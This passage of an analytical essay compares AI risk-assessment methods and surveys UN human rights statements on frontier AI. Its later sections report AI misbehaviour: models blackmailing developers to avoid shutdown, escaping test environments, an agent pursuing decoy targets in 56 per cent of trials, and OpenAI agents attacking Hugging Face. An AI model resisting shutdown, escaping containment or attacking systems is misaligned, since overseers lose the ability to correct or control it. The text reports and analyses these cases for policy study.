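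A 2015 law lets Wales's Future Generations Commissioner review how public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The Commissioner can make recommendations, and a body that rejects one must publicly explain why. An AI developer could similarly have a representative of future generations examine a release decision. Even without a veto, the representative would be useful if the developer had to answer her, because its reasons for a risky release would then be on record.

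The obvious objection is that anyone can claim to speak for billions of people who do not yet exist and so cannot contradict the claim. A developer may say that future generations would want it to release its model quickly because they would benefit from the medicines the model helps to discover, while a campaigner may say that they would want the developer to stop.

Proxies for living people are easier to check than proxies for future people. HUDERIA allows parents and child-protection advocates to take part on behalf of children, but children can often say something for themselves, and they can criticise what their proxies did once they grow up. The members of an association, such as the older Swiss women in the climate case, can replace its leaders or leave. Future people may judge their representative harshly, but probably only after she has died.

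The objection is a good reason to limit what a representative of future people may claim. She cannot know whether people in 2150 will prefer cheap energy or quiet countryside, but she can be much more confident that they will not want to die of an engineered disease and will want to be able to change how they are governed. If she sticks to interests that nearly everybody has, publishes her assumptions and lets other people challenge them, it matters less that nobody elected her.

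A representative for future generations would also be more useful for some hazards than for others. She would have little to add about an epidemic that could kill people next year, because people now alive already have good reason to object to it. With a gradual loss of control, however, people today might enjoy decades of convenience from systems that their grandchildren could no longer switch off. A survey of current users could show strong support for those systems, and the representative might be the only person in the assessment whose job was to object.

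## How severity and likelihood scores treat rare disasters

A hazard with a low score may get little attention, however many people, living or unborn, the assessor counts. Teams use scores to decide how much more work a system needs and who should review it. Most methods calculate the score from severity and likelihood. The EU AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the two, as Mantelero notes, but leaves open how to combine them. The method chosen can determine whether a rare disaster scores high or low.

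### Canada's questionnaire

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that federal departments must complete for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The points for the risk questions add up to a "raw impact score" of at most 169.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
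|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

A department can also earn up to 77 points for mitigation. It deducts 15 per cent from the raw score only if it earns at least 80 per cent of those points (62 or more). The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines one of four impact levels: little to no impact (up to 25 per cent), moderate (26 to 50), high (51 to 75) or very high (76 and above). Some requirements, such as peer review and human involvement in decisions, become stricter at higher levels.

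The deduction can move a system down a level. A system with 130 raw points scores 77 per cent, which puts it in the highest level. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 110.5 points, or 65 per cent, which is one level lower. Mantelero found no evidence behind either the 80 per cent threshold or the 15 per cent deduction. Many systems score far below this. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a form completed on an earlier version of the tool, records 30 raw points and 29 mitigation points for a system that helps officials prioritise active claims. That put the system in the lowest level, with no peer review or notice required.

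The Government of Canada describes no separate score for likelihood. Departments consider the risk that somebody will exploit the system, but only as one of several indicators in the project area. Leaving out a likelihood score is reasonable for a system that handles thousands of claims a year, where some errors are practically certain. It also prevents a department from downplaying a grave harm by calling it improbable.

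But a total score can still hide a grave harm. Suppose a department gave the worst possible answer to all 20 questions about impact and scored nothing anywhere else. It would score 52 points out of 169, or 31 per cent, and its system would be rated as having moderate impact. A single impact question is worth 2.6 points on average, about 1.5 per cent of the total, so one extreme answer hardly changes the result. Data questions carry more points than impact questions. Mantelero made a similar objection to an earlier version, in which fundamental rights accounted for at most 20 of 126 points on a generous reading.

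The rule for missing information is worse for rare disasters. Under this rule, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. A developer that applied the rule to the pathogen case would get a lower score by never testing its model for weapons uplift than by testing it and finding some. Under the Turing Institute's proposal for HUDERIA, by contrast, a team that answers "unsure" to questions such as whether its system has a legal basis should find out before going further, with expert help where appropriate.

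Canada designed its tool for administrative decisions, so it would be unfair to criticise its scoring for missing an epidemic. But the government offers the tool to anyone under an open licence, and a company that reused the scoring for a general-purpose model would also inherit the dilution and the rule on unknown answers.

### The Turing proposal's sum

In *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI*, the Turing team scores each possible harm separately:

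risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity is scored from 1 (moderate or minor) to 4 (catastrophic), and likelihood from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The number of people affected is scored 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million, and 2 above that. The three scores add up to an index between 2.5 and 10. A harm is low risk up to 5, moderate at 5.5 or 6, high from 6.5 to 7.5, and very high from 8.

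Leslie and colleagues add the scores because they regard the categories as roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by some factor. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. For example, 10 times 100 is 1,000, and adding their base-ten logarithms, 1 and 2, gives 3, the logarithm of 1,000. They also base their general recommendations on the highest score that any one harm receives, so a team cannot hide a terrible result among forty mild ones, which it could do with the Canadian tool.

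For the pathogen case, a developer would enter 4 for gravity, 2 for the number of people and 1 for likelihood. The total is 7, which is a high risk. An unlikely epidemic can never be rated a very high risk, however many people it would kill. A temporary loss of dignity for more than a million people also scores 7 if it is likely (2 + 2 + 3). A lasting loss of dignity for 20,000 people scores 8 if it is very likely (3 + 1 + 4), which is higher than the score for an unlikely epidemic that would kill everyone.

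The practical difference between a 7 and an 8 is not enormous, since Leslie and colleagues recommend full diligence and comprehensive stakeholder engagement for both. At 8 or more, they also explicitly direct the team to consider whether the risk is unacceptable because nobody can reduce it enough. It is strange that they leave this out for an epidemic that scores 7.

### Mantelero's matrices

Mantelero objects to numbers altogether. He thinks an assessor can measure the temperature of a room but not, in the same sense, how much discrimination a credit scoring system causes. His method uses labels from low to very high and combines them in tables, or matrices, two at a time:

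- probability and exposure (how far the people at risk could be affected) give likelihood;
- gravity and the effort needed to reverse the harm give severity;
- likelihood and severity give the overall impact on one right.

Each matrix has four levels on each axis. There is no middle level, so an undecided assessor cannot default to the average, and more of the scale is left for high risks. The assessor rates each right separately and never combines the results, because protecting personal data well does not make a discriminatory credit scoring system more acceptable. A competing interest may justify an impact, but the assessor considers it only after rating the impact on each right.

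The pathogen case would get the top label for gravity, effort and exposure, and a low one for probability. Severity would then be very high. The overall score depends on how the experts have filled in two matrix cells. The first combines low probability with very high exposure to give a likelihood, and the second combines that likelihood with very high severity. Mantelero wants experts to design the matrices for each context and record their choices. One team could therefore rate the epidemic "medium" and another "very high", even though both followed the method. An outsider could at least see from the record where they differed.

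Mantelero also criticises the way Leslie and colleagues count people. If a national health service uses an AI system that discriminates against the 5,000 patients with a rare disease, the Turing proposal gives the lowest score for numbers even though every one of them may suffer. He would use the share of the affected group instead. This is fairer to small minorities, but it hides the size of the group. The 5,000 patients and the 8 billion people an engineered epidemic might reach would both count as 100 per cent. BSR's sample criteria have the same problem because they measure the scope of a harm as a fraction of "the relevant population", although BSR sometimes substitutes numerical ranges for a particular client. An assessor needs both the share and the absolute number to take account of both cases.

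Public authorities have begun to use assessments like Mantelero's. He helped the Catalan Data Protection Authority develop a model. According to the authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted it. The Catalan authority recommends teams with expertise in AI, fundamental rights and risk management. A team would also need a biologist to fill in the two decisive boxes for the pathogen case.

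HUDERIA, as the Council of Europe adopted it, has no fixed rule for combining severity and probability, and leaves the choice to its users.

### A grid that reverses the order

A user who has no rule to follow may well adopt the five-by-five grid that many companies use for ordinary business risks. An analyst scores a hazard's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 each, then multiplies the two scores. The two hazards below are invented.

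| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 3 | 5 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Grid score | 12 | 5 |
| Chance of happening | 50% | 0.01% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths | 5 | 1,000 |

Hazard A looks more than twice as bad as hazard B on the grid, even though B is 200 times as bad in expected deaths. The analyst has applied the grid correctly. B's score would be no higher if it could kill everyone on Earth, because severity stops at 5. Of the 25 boxes on the grid, 15 have a score above 5, including the one for a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 3.

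Part of the trouble is that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they only put things in order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. If an analyst relabels the five severity levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and leaves likelihood alone, the levels stay in the same order. But hazard A now scores 400 and hazard B scores 10,000, which reverses their ranking even though no fact about either hazard has changed. The ranking therefore depends on which numbers the analyst chose as labels.

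The top severity box also has no upper limit. If it starts at 1,000 deaths, it covers both an industrial disaster that kills 1,000 people and human extinction, which would kill about 8 million times as many. The bottom likelihood box is similarly broad. BSR's sample criteria put everything from 0 to 10 per cent into one level, so a chance of one in a hundred gets the same score as a chance of one in a billion. For an epidemic that would kill 10 million people, the first means 100,000 expected deaths and the second means 0.01. A bottom box this wide can hide a serious hazard, but it can also make a far-fetched one look as credible as hazard B.

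Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, described most of these problems in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than a tenth. It can give the same rating to hazards of very different size, and sometimes a higher rating to the smaller one. He also found that when the more severe hazards are the less probable ones, an analyst who ranked them at random would do better than one who used a matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains.

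A two-by-two grid, with chance and loss each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5, shows how this can happen. A hazard below 0.5 on both scales is "low", and one above 0.5 on either is at least "medium". In a group of hazards whose chance and loss always add up to 0.75, the worse hazards are also the rarer ones. A hazard in this group with a chance of 0.6 and a loss of 0.15 is medium, although its expected loss is only 0.09. One with a chance of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is low, although its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium hazard in the group has a smaller expected loss than every low one.

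AI hazards are quite likely to follow this pattern. A general-purpose model gives many people slightly wrong answers every day and might, very rarely, help someone start an epidemic. Leslie and colleagues knew of Cox's criticisms. They report testing their grid against such problems, and they treat its output as provisional until stakeholders have given their views. That is a reasonable safeguard against coarse scores, but it does not remove the limits at the top and bottom of their scales.

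### Severity first

Human rights practice handles much of this problem well by not multiplying severity by likelihood. Under the UN Guiding Principles, severity comes before probability, and the UN's official guide calls severity the "predominant factor". A company therefore cannot excuse neglecting a grave and irreversible harm on the grounds that it is unlikely. This rule puts hazard B before hazard A without requiring an estimate of expected deaths. Leslie and colleagues add that no quantified cost-benefit analysis can capture human rights risks, so a defender of the rule need not accept expected deaths as the standard.

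A weaker wording of the rule can also give priority to a rare disaster. As BSR summarises it, a company should first address the impacts that are most severe and likely, or those that a delayed response would make irremediable. An engineered epidemic is too unlikely to meet the first description, but it clearly meets the second because nobody can recall a released pathogen.

Assessment methods follow the rule unevenly.

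| Method | Role of likelihood | Result for a grave but unlikely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | No separate score | Other answers can dilute it |
| Leslie and colleagues, first stage | 1 to 4 points, added to severity | High risk at most |
| Leslie and colleagues, later stage | None, or secondary | Severity decides |
| Mantelero | Combined with severity in a matrix | Depends on the experts' matrix |
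| BSR | One of four criteria | Priority if delay would make it irremediable |
| Dutch interior ministry | None | Seriousness decides |
| HUDERIA | Left to the users | Depends on the users |

The Dutch interior ministry's method, which Mantelero describes, is the purest case of grading severity without likelihood. An official grades how seriously an algorithm affects the core of a right, and a serious interference needs a justification. Mantelero considers the method incomplete because it ignores probability. He is probably right about ordinary systems, since an official would have to treat an unlikely danger the same as a daily one.

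The rule of putting severity first tends to fail in the first stage of the Turing proposal, which decides how thorough the rest of the work should be. In that stage, Leslie and colleagues add probability to the score. They cite the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which accepts that probability will necessarily play a part in the initial scoping. In the full impact assessment, they rank harms by severity and consider probability afterwards or not at all. But a rare disaster is most likely to be dropped in the first stage, when the team knows least, so it may never reach that ranking. HUDERIA's triage has the same weakness.

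A company can also end up breaking the rule when it passes the results on. BSR uses five levels so that its clients can enter the findings in their general risk management systems. If a client's system multiplies severity by likelihood, hazard A will rank above hazard B, even though the human rights team ranked them correctly.

BSR's highest level for the seriousness of a harm covers irreversible damage to physical well-being, which includes a single death. A chatbot that gives one patient fatal advice therefore reaches the same level as a model that helps to cause an epidemic. The number of people affected should separate the two, but it may not if the assessor records it only as a share of the relevant group. The chatbot then ranks higher because its harm is more likely. Severity-first ranking was a good correction for companies that ignored rare but serious abuses, but it is less good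 at distinguishing one death from a billion.

### Four repairs

The simplest repair is a severity override, which sends any harm above a set level to full assessment, whatever its likelihood. Hazard B would go through because its severity score is 5, regardless of its severity multiplied by its likelihood. A team can apply an override before it has any reliable numbers, which is a large advantage for a new model. But if one possible death is enough to trigger the override, almost every general-purpose model will trigger it many times, and the team still won't know where to begin. A level such as 1,000 deaths from one event would be more useful.

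Logarithmic scales help with the ranking itself. If each figure is scored by its power of ten, hazard A gets 1 for its 10 deaths and about −0.3 for its 50 per cent chance, for a total of about 0.7. Hazard B gets 7 for its 10 million deaths and −4 for its chance of one in 10,000, for a total of 3. These totals are the logarithms of the expected deaths, 5 and 1,000, so the order is right. The assessor only has to get the number of zeros roughly right, so she doesn't need to know whether the toll would be 10 million or 14 million.

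This works only if the scales have no artificial ends. In the Turing proposal, each tenfold increase in the number of people above 10,000 adds half a point, until the scale stops at a million. If it continued, 8 billion people would score 3.5 instead of 2, and the epidemic would rise from 7 to 8.5, a very high risk. But the likelihood scale would have to continue as well, also at half a point per factor of ten. If "unlikely" means about one in a hundred, an epidemic with a chance of one in a million would then lose two points and end at 6.5, slightly below the original 7. Removing the limits is still worthwhile, because the score then depends on what the assessor believes about the epidemic and not on where the scale stops.

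The same arithmetic suggests that the Turing categories may not be logarithmic. If each level of likelihood were a hundred times the one below and "likely" meant 60 per cent, "possible" would have to mean 0.6 per cent, and few people use the word that way. Mantelero makes the related complaint that Leslie and colleagues never explain how they chose the balance between severity and likelihood.

In scenario analysis, assessors describe how harm could occur before they score it. In *HH4AI*, a method for rights assessments under the EU AI Act (Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues, 2025), a team describes concrete situations in which a system could compromise fundamental rights. For each one, the team considers how severe the harm would be for individuals and society, how hard it would be to reverse, how long it would last and how well existing measures would control it. A written scenario would make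 the pathogen case hard to overlook. Unlike a score, it could also show a developer the steps at which a safeguard might stop the user.

However, a team using this method writes scenarios only for impacts that have passed an earlier checklist. Ceravolo and colleagues filter the checklist by the system's type, stage of development and field of use to avoid irrelevant questions. These filters are sensible for their worked example, an imaginary healthcare triage service. But a general-purpose model used mostly for homework has no field of use that suggests weapons, so the filters could remove a weapons scenario before anyone writes it. A severity override at the checklist stage would prevent this.

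The last repair is a fixed threshold that the team may not trade against anything else. It can be a limit on probability, like the individual and societal limits that the British safety regulator uses, or on capability, like Anthropic's CB-1. Leslie and colleagues' "prohibitive" risk factors are similar. For example, a team that cannot establish a legal basis for its system should stop, however good its other answers are. Leslie and colleagues could have treated weapons uplift the same way. The drawback is that somebody has to measure whatever the threshold refers to, and a small measurement error near the threshold can change the outcome.

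These methods can be used together. An override should come first, to keep the hazard in the assessment. Scenarios then show what has to go wrong, and tests show whether the model passes a capability threshold. A logarithmic ranking is worth doing only once there is something to rank.

### When a guess decides the ranking

Giving more weight to severity creates the opposite danger. Suppose someone claims that a spelling checker has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to human extinction. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths, more than for a product that is certain to kill 1,000 people. If someone else puts the chance at one in a billion, the figure falls to 8. The ranking depends entirely on which guess the assessor uses, and no test of the spelling checker could show which is closer to the truth.

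Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the money. If you doubt him, he can threaten a larger harm. A campaigner could do the same to an assessor by counting everyone who might live over the next million years. A developer could also do it by claiming that its product has a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity and that any delay would be unforgivable.

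It is better to examine the evidence for a probability than to ignore every probability below some cut-off, because a cut-off would bring back the bottom box of the grid and lose hazard B again. The international tribunal on seabed mining required states to act on plausible indications of a risk. An assessor could similarly require a description of how the system could lead to the disaster and some evidence about at least one of the steps. Unlike the spelling checker, the pathogen case meets this standard because developers and independent researchers have tested how much models help with laboratory work.

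She can then work out how wrong the estimate would have to be before it changed the decision. Hazard B would kill 10 million people, so at a probability of one in 2 million its expected deaths would be 5, the same as hazard A's. The estimate was one in 10,000, so even if it were 100 times too high, hazard B would still deserve more attention. The assessor doesn't need to defend the exact figure, only the weaker claim that the chance is above one in 2 million. Where two hazards' expected deaths are closer together, she should admit she cannot rank them.

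### What testers can estimate

For weapons uplift, a simple model has four inputs:

extra expected deaths = number of people who try in a year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × deaths if one succeeds

Suppose that ten people a year try, that each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model, and that a success would kill 10 million people. These invented figures give a yearly chance of about 0.01 per cent and 1,000 expected deaths, the same as hazard B. The estimate from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial implied that a model multiplies the chance of completing three independent steps by about 2.7. That multiplier would raise expected deaths to 2,700, of which the model accounts for 1,700.

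Over three steps, the ends of the trial's statistical interval are multipliers of 0.4 and 18, which give anything from 600 fewer deaths to 17,000 more. The trial measured only how much AI helps, and the other inputs may be further off. If only one person tries in a year and the chance of success is one in a million, every result is a hundred times smaller, and the central estimate falls from 1,700 to 17. Product tests cannot show a developer how many people want to cause an epidemic, so it would have to rely on police and intelligence services, which may not know either.

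So a laboratory trial cannot yet give the yearly probability of an engineered epidemic to within a factor of ten, and perhaps not within a factor of a thousand. Such trials are much more useful for comparing models. If a new model doubles novices' success rate relative to the old one, expected deaths roughly double too, whatever the number of attackers. A developer can use that result to decide whether to release the new model, but it does not let an assessor compare epidemics with wrongful benefit refusals.

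Loss of control is easier to measure in one respect, because testers can run the same agent many times. GPT-5.6 Sol went after OpenAI's decoy targets in 56 per cent of trials, which is a frequency like an error rate at the welfare agency. Astra's result was zero, but an event that never happens in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 clean trials, the rate could be as high as about 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million clean trials, and the result would hold only for conditions like those of the test.

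A likelihood score also depends on whether it is measured per task or per year. A behavior that occurs once in a million tasks would go in the lowest box of any grid in this comparison, but it will occur about ten times a year if customers give the agent 10 million tasks a year. The likelihood levels in the Turing proposal and in BSR's sample criteria don't specify a period or a number of uses, so an assessor may rate a behavior "unlikely" when it is almost certain to happen before the next review.

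## How UN human rights bodies have described the risks of generative and frontier AI

Assessors must identify harms before they can score them, and they might consult the United Nations bodies that interpret and promote human rights. For several years, these bodies wrote mostly about AI's effects on privacy, equality, work and public debate. In September 2026, the UN's most senior human rights official warned that the most capable systems, often called frontier AI, could threaten humanity's existence.

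### Who speaks for human rights at the UN

Several bodies publish on the subject, and their authority differs.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | 47 states elected by the General Assembly | Pass resolutions and appoint experts |
| High Commissioner for Human Rights and his office (OHCHR) | A senior UN official and his staff | Report, advise and make public statements |
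| Treaty committees | Independent experts elected by the states that joined each treaty | Monitor a binding treaty and publish interpretations of it |
| Special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups | Unpaid experts appointed by the Council | Report on one subject or country and write to governments and companies |

None of these bodies can give orders to a company or force a state to comply. The treaty committees come closest to making law, because the treaties they interpret are binding. One of these committees, the Human Rights Committee, wrote General Comment 36 on the right to life.

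The experts in the last row each work within a mandate, and neither had a particular reason to discuss engineered epidemics. Irene Khan, the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, presented a report in June 2026 on governing digital technology in the age of AI. *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere* (Dolgoff, 2026) describes a debate about expression and access to information. Bailliet, the independent expert on international solidarity, wrote about global inequality and equal access to AI.

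By 2024 there was enough of this material for OHCHR to map it. The Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report* (2024) describes how Scott Campbell, a senior official, gave the Council an overview of what all four kinds of body had recommended on new digital technologies and of the gaps he saw.

### The B-Tech taxonomy

OHCHR's B-Tech project advises technology companies and governments on the UN Guiding Principles. The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) announced three papers that November, after six months of research and consultation on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or computer code. One paper gives general recommendations, another reviews what companies were already doing, and the third is a taxonomy of human rights risks.

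The taxonomy covers ten rights or groups of rights:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm;
- equality before the law and protection against discrimination;
- privacy;
- property;
- freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion;
- freedom of expression and access to information;
- participation in public affairs;
- work;
- the rights of the child;
- culture, art and science.

Most everyday complaints about generative AI fit somewhere on this list. A fake sexual image of a schoolgirl comes under several headings, and an illustrator whose pictures a company copied for training could appeal to property, work or culture. The list has no separate heading for weapons, loss of control or the right to life. An assessor in the pathogen case would have to put the epidemic under freedom from physical and psychological harm, the heading she would also use for a chatbot that bullies a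 teenager.

B-Tech claims that the most significant harms to people from generative AI "are in fact impacts on internationally agreed human rights". The same is true of nearly anything that badly hurts people, including an epidemic, so the claim is a better argument for using human rights language than for using a list of rights to search for dangers. B-Tech also recommends that these impacts "should be the focus of State and company action". This does not follow, because preventing a harm may require focusing on its cause. Every death from contaminated water is a health impact, for example, but an inspector who wants to prevent more deaths tests the water.

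The UN B-Tech Project rightly addresses companies that develop advanced foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products). It recommends that they carry out thorough human rights due diligence, and expects this to help everyone further along the supply chain. Unlike Article 27 of the EU AI Act, this recommendation would apply to the developer in the pathogen case.

A developer knows less than a deployer about where people will use its model. In UNRIC's interview *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an OHCHR staff member explains that the human rights implications depend on the tool, the sector and the wider context, such as the state of the rule of law in a country. That is good advice for assessing a tool for police officers, but a model's ability to help with a pathogen is much the same in every sector, and a developer could study it before choosing a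 market.

### Resolutions and reports up to June 2026

The Human Rights Council's 2023 resolution on new digital technologies encouraged states and technology companies to implement the Guiding Principles online and offline. On 7 July 2025, the Council adopted *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, a five-page resolution, without a vote. Such resolutions matter mainly for the work they start, and this one led to a report by the High Commissioner the following year.

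Two other UN reports came before the Council at the same session in 2025. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) studied states and businesses that procure and deploy AI but do not develop it. According to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, the group found that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding laws, but that regulation was still fragmented and lacked agreed definitions. The study covers the welfare agency that buys a system, but not the company in the pathogen case, because that company develops its own model.

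OHCHR covered developers in the other report. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* describes it as a study of how states, and the companies that design, develop and implement AI, can apply the Guiding Principles. The two reports covered different parts of the supply chain, so the working group's narrow scope does not show that the UN ignored developers.

The report that followed from the 2025 resolution is the most relevant to catastrophic hazards, although catastrophe does not seem to have been its main concern. *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, dates it to 18 June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In it, OHCHR examined what due diligence requires of states rather than of companies. In international law, due diligence is the reasonable care a state must take to prevent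 harm. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* explains that OHCHR traced the idea to two old disputes. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farmland in the United States. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania had failed to warn ships about mines in its waters.

Both disputes concerned physical damage that a state should have prevented on its own territory or warned others about, and in *Trail Smelter* a private company caused it. They are fairly similar to the pathogen case, where a company in one country sells a model and people die in others, and much less similar to the case of a welfare agency that wrongly refuses its own residents.

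García Salamanca reports that the duty depends on what a state knows or ought to know, so a government cannot claim it was unaware of a risk that scientists have already documented. OHCHR also relied on precaution, under which a state may have to forgo a system in a sensitive area if nobody can adequately assess or reduce its risks. In García Salamanca's reading, a state must in effect show that its use of a system is safe, and the people affected need not prove that it has harmed them.

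A lawyer could apply all of this to weapons uplift, since developers' own trials have documented it. But OHCHR's examples all involve an authority using AI on people. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists the high-risk areas as law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare administration and military applications. The list does not include selling a general-purpose model to the public, although OHCHR does want states to regulate private developers.

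According to García Salamanca's summary, the OHCHR report treats AI agents mainly as a source of opacity, because the interactions of several agents are hard to follow and explain. This is a problem for someone who wants to contest a decision. In the agent case, however, the hospital may fully understand what the agent is doing and still be unable to stop it.

CADE reports that OHCHR also widened due diligence, which must capture collective, group-based and cumulative harms as well as individual ones. This resembles Smuha's argument for recognising societal harm, and it would let an assessor record an epidemic without naming its victims. García Salamanca's main criticism is that OHCHR proposed no binding way to make an unwilling state carry out these assessments. OHCHR ended by inviting states to use its advisory services.

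### What the High Commissioner said before and after the summer of 2026

In November 2025, High Commissioner Volker Türk opened a UN forum on business and human rights in Geneva by warning that companies could easily misuse generative AI without proper checks (UN News, *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge*, 2025). According to Kurdistan24's *UN Rights Chief Warns Generative AI Could Become “A Modern-Day Frankenstein's Monster”*, he mentioned threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and work. All four are headings in the B-Tech taxonomy.

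In February 2026 he spoke to UN News (2026) at an AI summit in New Delhi. The outlet summarized his view of the biggest human rights risk from AI's rapid expansion as "inequity, bias and discrimination". He used the Frankenstein comparison again, but applied it to developers who do not understand basic social and ethical principles. He was criticizing those developers more than predicting that AI would escape human control.

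Seven months later, his emphasis had changed. In *HRC63*, his opening speech to the Council's 63rd session on 7 September, Türk (2026) said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety, red lines agreed between the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains, and independent verification. He said a system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful".

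The Hugging Face incident almost certainly prompted this. In a Reuters report carried by Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026), a spokeswoman for Türk's office referred to "dangerous agent-training behaviours" in that incident. The mention of blackmail probably alludes to tests. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes that more than one laboratory has published evaluations in which models behaved that way. The Next Web also claims that Türk named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but no AI company appears in the transcript of the speech.

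In his sentence about escape and blackmail, Türk described something a system does in a test and drew a conclusion from it, which is how a hazard-first assessor works. He mentioned none of the three units of a rights assessment: an affected group, a decision about someone, or an infringed right.

This is not a very good threshold, though, because a system's capability differs from its tendency to misbehave. A weak model can attempt blackmail, while Astra, which is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, left OpenAI's decoys alone. A regulator who wrote Türk's sentence into law would have to decide whether it covers what a model can do, what it tends to do, or only the combination.

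In the same speech he asked governments to consider what AI does to employment, democracy and the environment. He spoke for about half an hour, mostly on wars, repression and discrimination, but he promised to make the relationship between AI and human agency a priority for the years ahead.

A week later he sent a letter to states and AI developers. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* quotes his warning that irreversible change would affect "generations of humanity to come". It also quotes his view that the race towards more powerful AI was a step towards "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". He wanted governments and companies to govern frontier models through international forums, based on human rights law.

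According to a Turkish news report on the letter, *BM Komiseri Türk'ten yapay zeka riskleriyle mücadele için acil ve anlamlı eylem*, Türk warned that failures of AI agents could stop essential services and leave whole populations without clean water, heating or financial services. This warning combines the hazard with the units of a rights assessment, because "whole populations" is an affected group and each lost service corresponds to a right. Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek report, adds that he saw possible effects on all human rights, from life and food to privacy and health.

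Even Türk's most alarming statement did not clearly cover the pathogen case, in which a private person uses a chatbot to grow a pathogen. In the Turkish report, he says that AI is eroding the safeguards that protect people from the *launch* of weapons of mass destruction. The Greek report uses a word that can mean either their development or their deployment. Launching suggests a state with an existing arsenal, whereas the user in the pathogen case has to make the weapon. In both reports the sentence follows a remark about AI and the pace of war, so Türk was probably thinking of states.

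The letter is clearer about who should decide. Newsbeast reports that Türk sees company self-regulation as an urgent first step but not a sufficient one, and that he thinks no company should be able to choose alone which risks the world has to accept. Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold seems to be the sort of choice he means.

### Catastrophe elsewhere in the UN

By then other parts of the UN were already discussing dangerous AI. In 2025 the General Assembly had created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and civil society. The Next Web reports that the Secretary-General described the problem in much the same way as Türk at the Dialogue's Geneva meeting in July 2026. The panel found in a preliminary report that AI capability was advancing faster than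 the understanding needed to govern it.

That finding affects human rights bodies as much as anyone, because an assessor cannot work out whose rights a model may infringe if scientists do not understand what it can do. The Dialogue held a separate session on human rights. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, Peggy Hicks, an OHCHR director, opened the second day.

The Security Council took up the matter on 23 September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed its members, the Associated Press reported. The Council has more legal power than any other UN body because it can make decisions that bind every member state. It used that power in Resolution 1540 (2004), which required all states to prohibit private groups and individuals from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That prohibition would cover the user in the pathogen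 case, but it is unclear whether a state must also stop a company from selling the model that helped him.

Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers. No member of the Human Rights Council has a veto, but the council's resolutions are not legally binding, so governments can disregard them.

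Security bodies generally deal with weapons and threats to peace, and human rights bodies with what institutions do to people, but their work overlaps, most clearly on autonomous weapons. In his September speech, Türk called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, after reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians. Nobody seems to have objected that arms control was outside the High Commissioner's remit. UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update* appears beside an item in which the Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross made a similar appeal for stricter controls.

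Human rights and security bodies can more easily both address autonomous weapons because there are already reports, even if unconfirmed, of their use and of particular deaths. An engineered epidemic and a lasting loss of control are still hypothetical. Both kinds of body are most likely to overlook these hazards, because human rights bodies wait until there is a victim and security bodies until there is an attacker.

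There are also no agreed red lines for either side to apply. The Next Web reports that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. A year later, governments had agreed on none. The Next Web also notes that the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act all concern how people use AI on other people, such as for social scoring or emotion recognition at work. They do not limit a system's capabilities.

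### Overlooked, or covered and left to others

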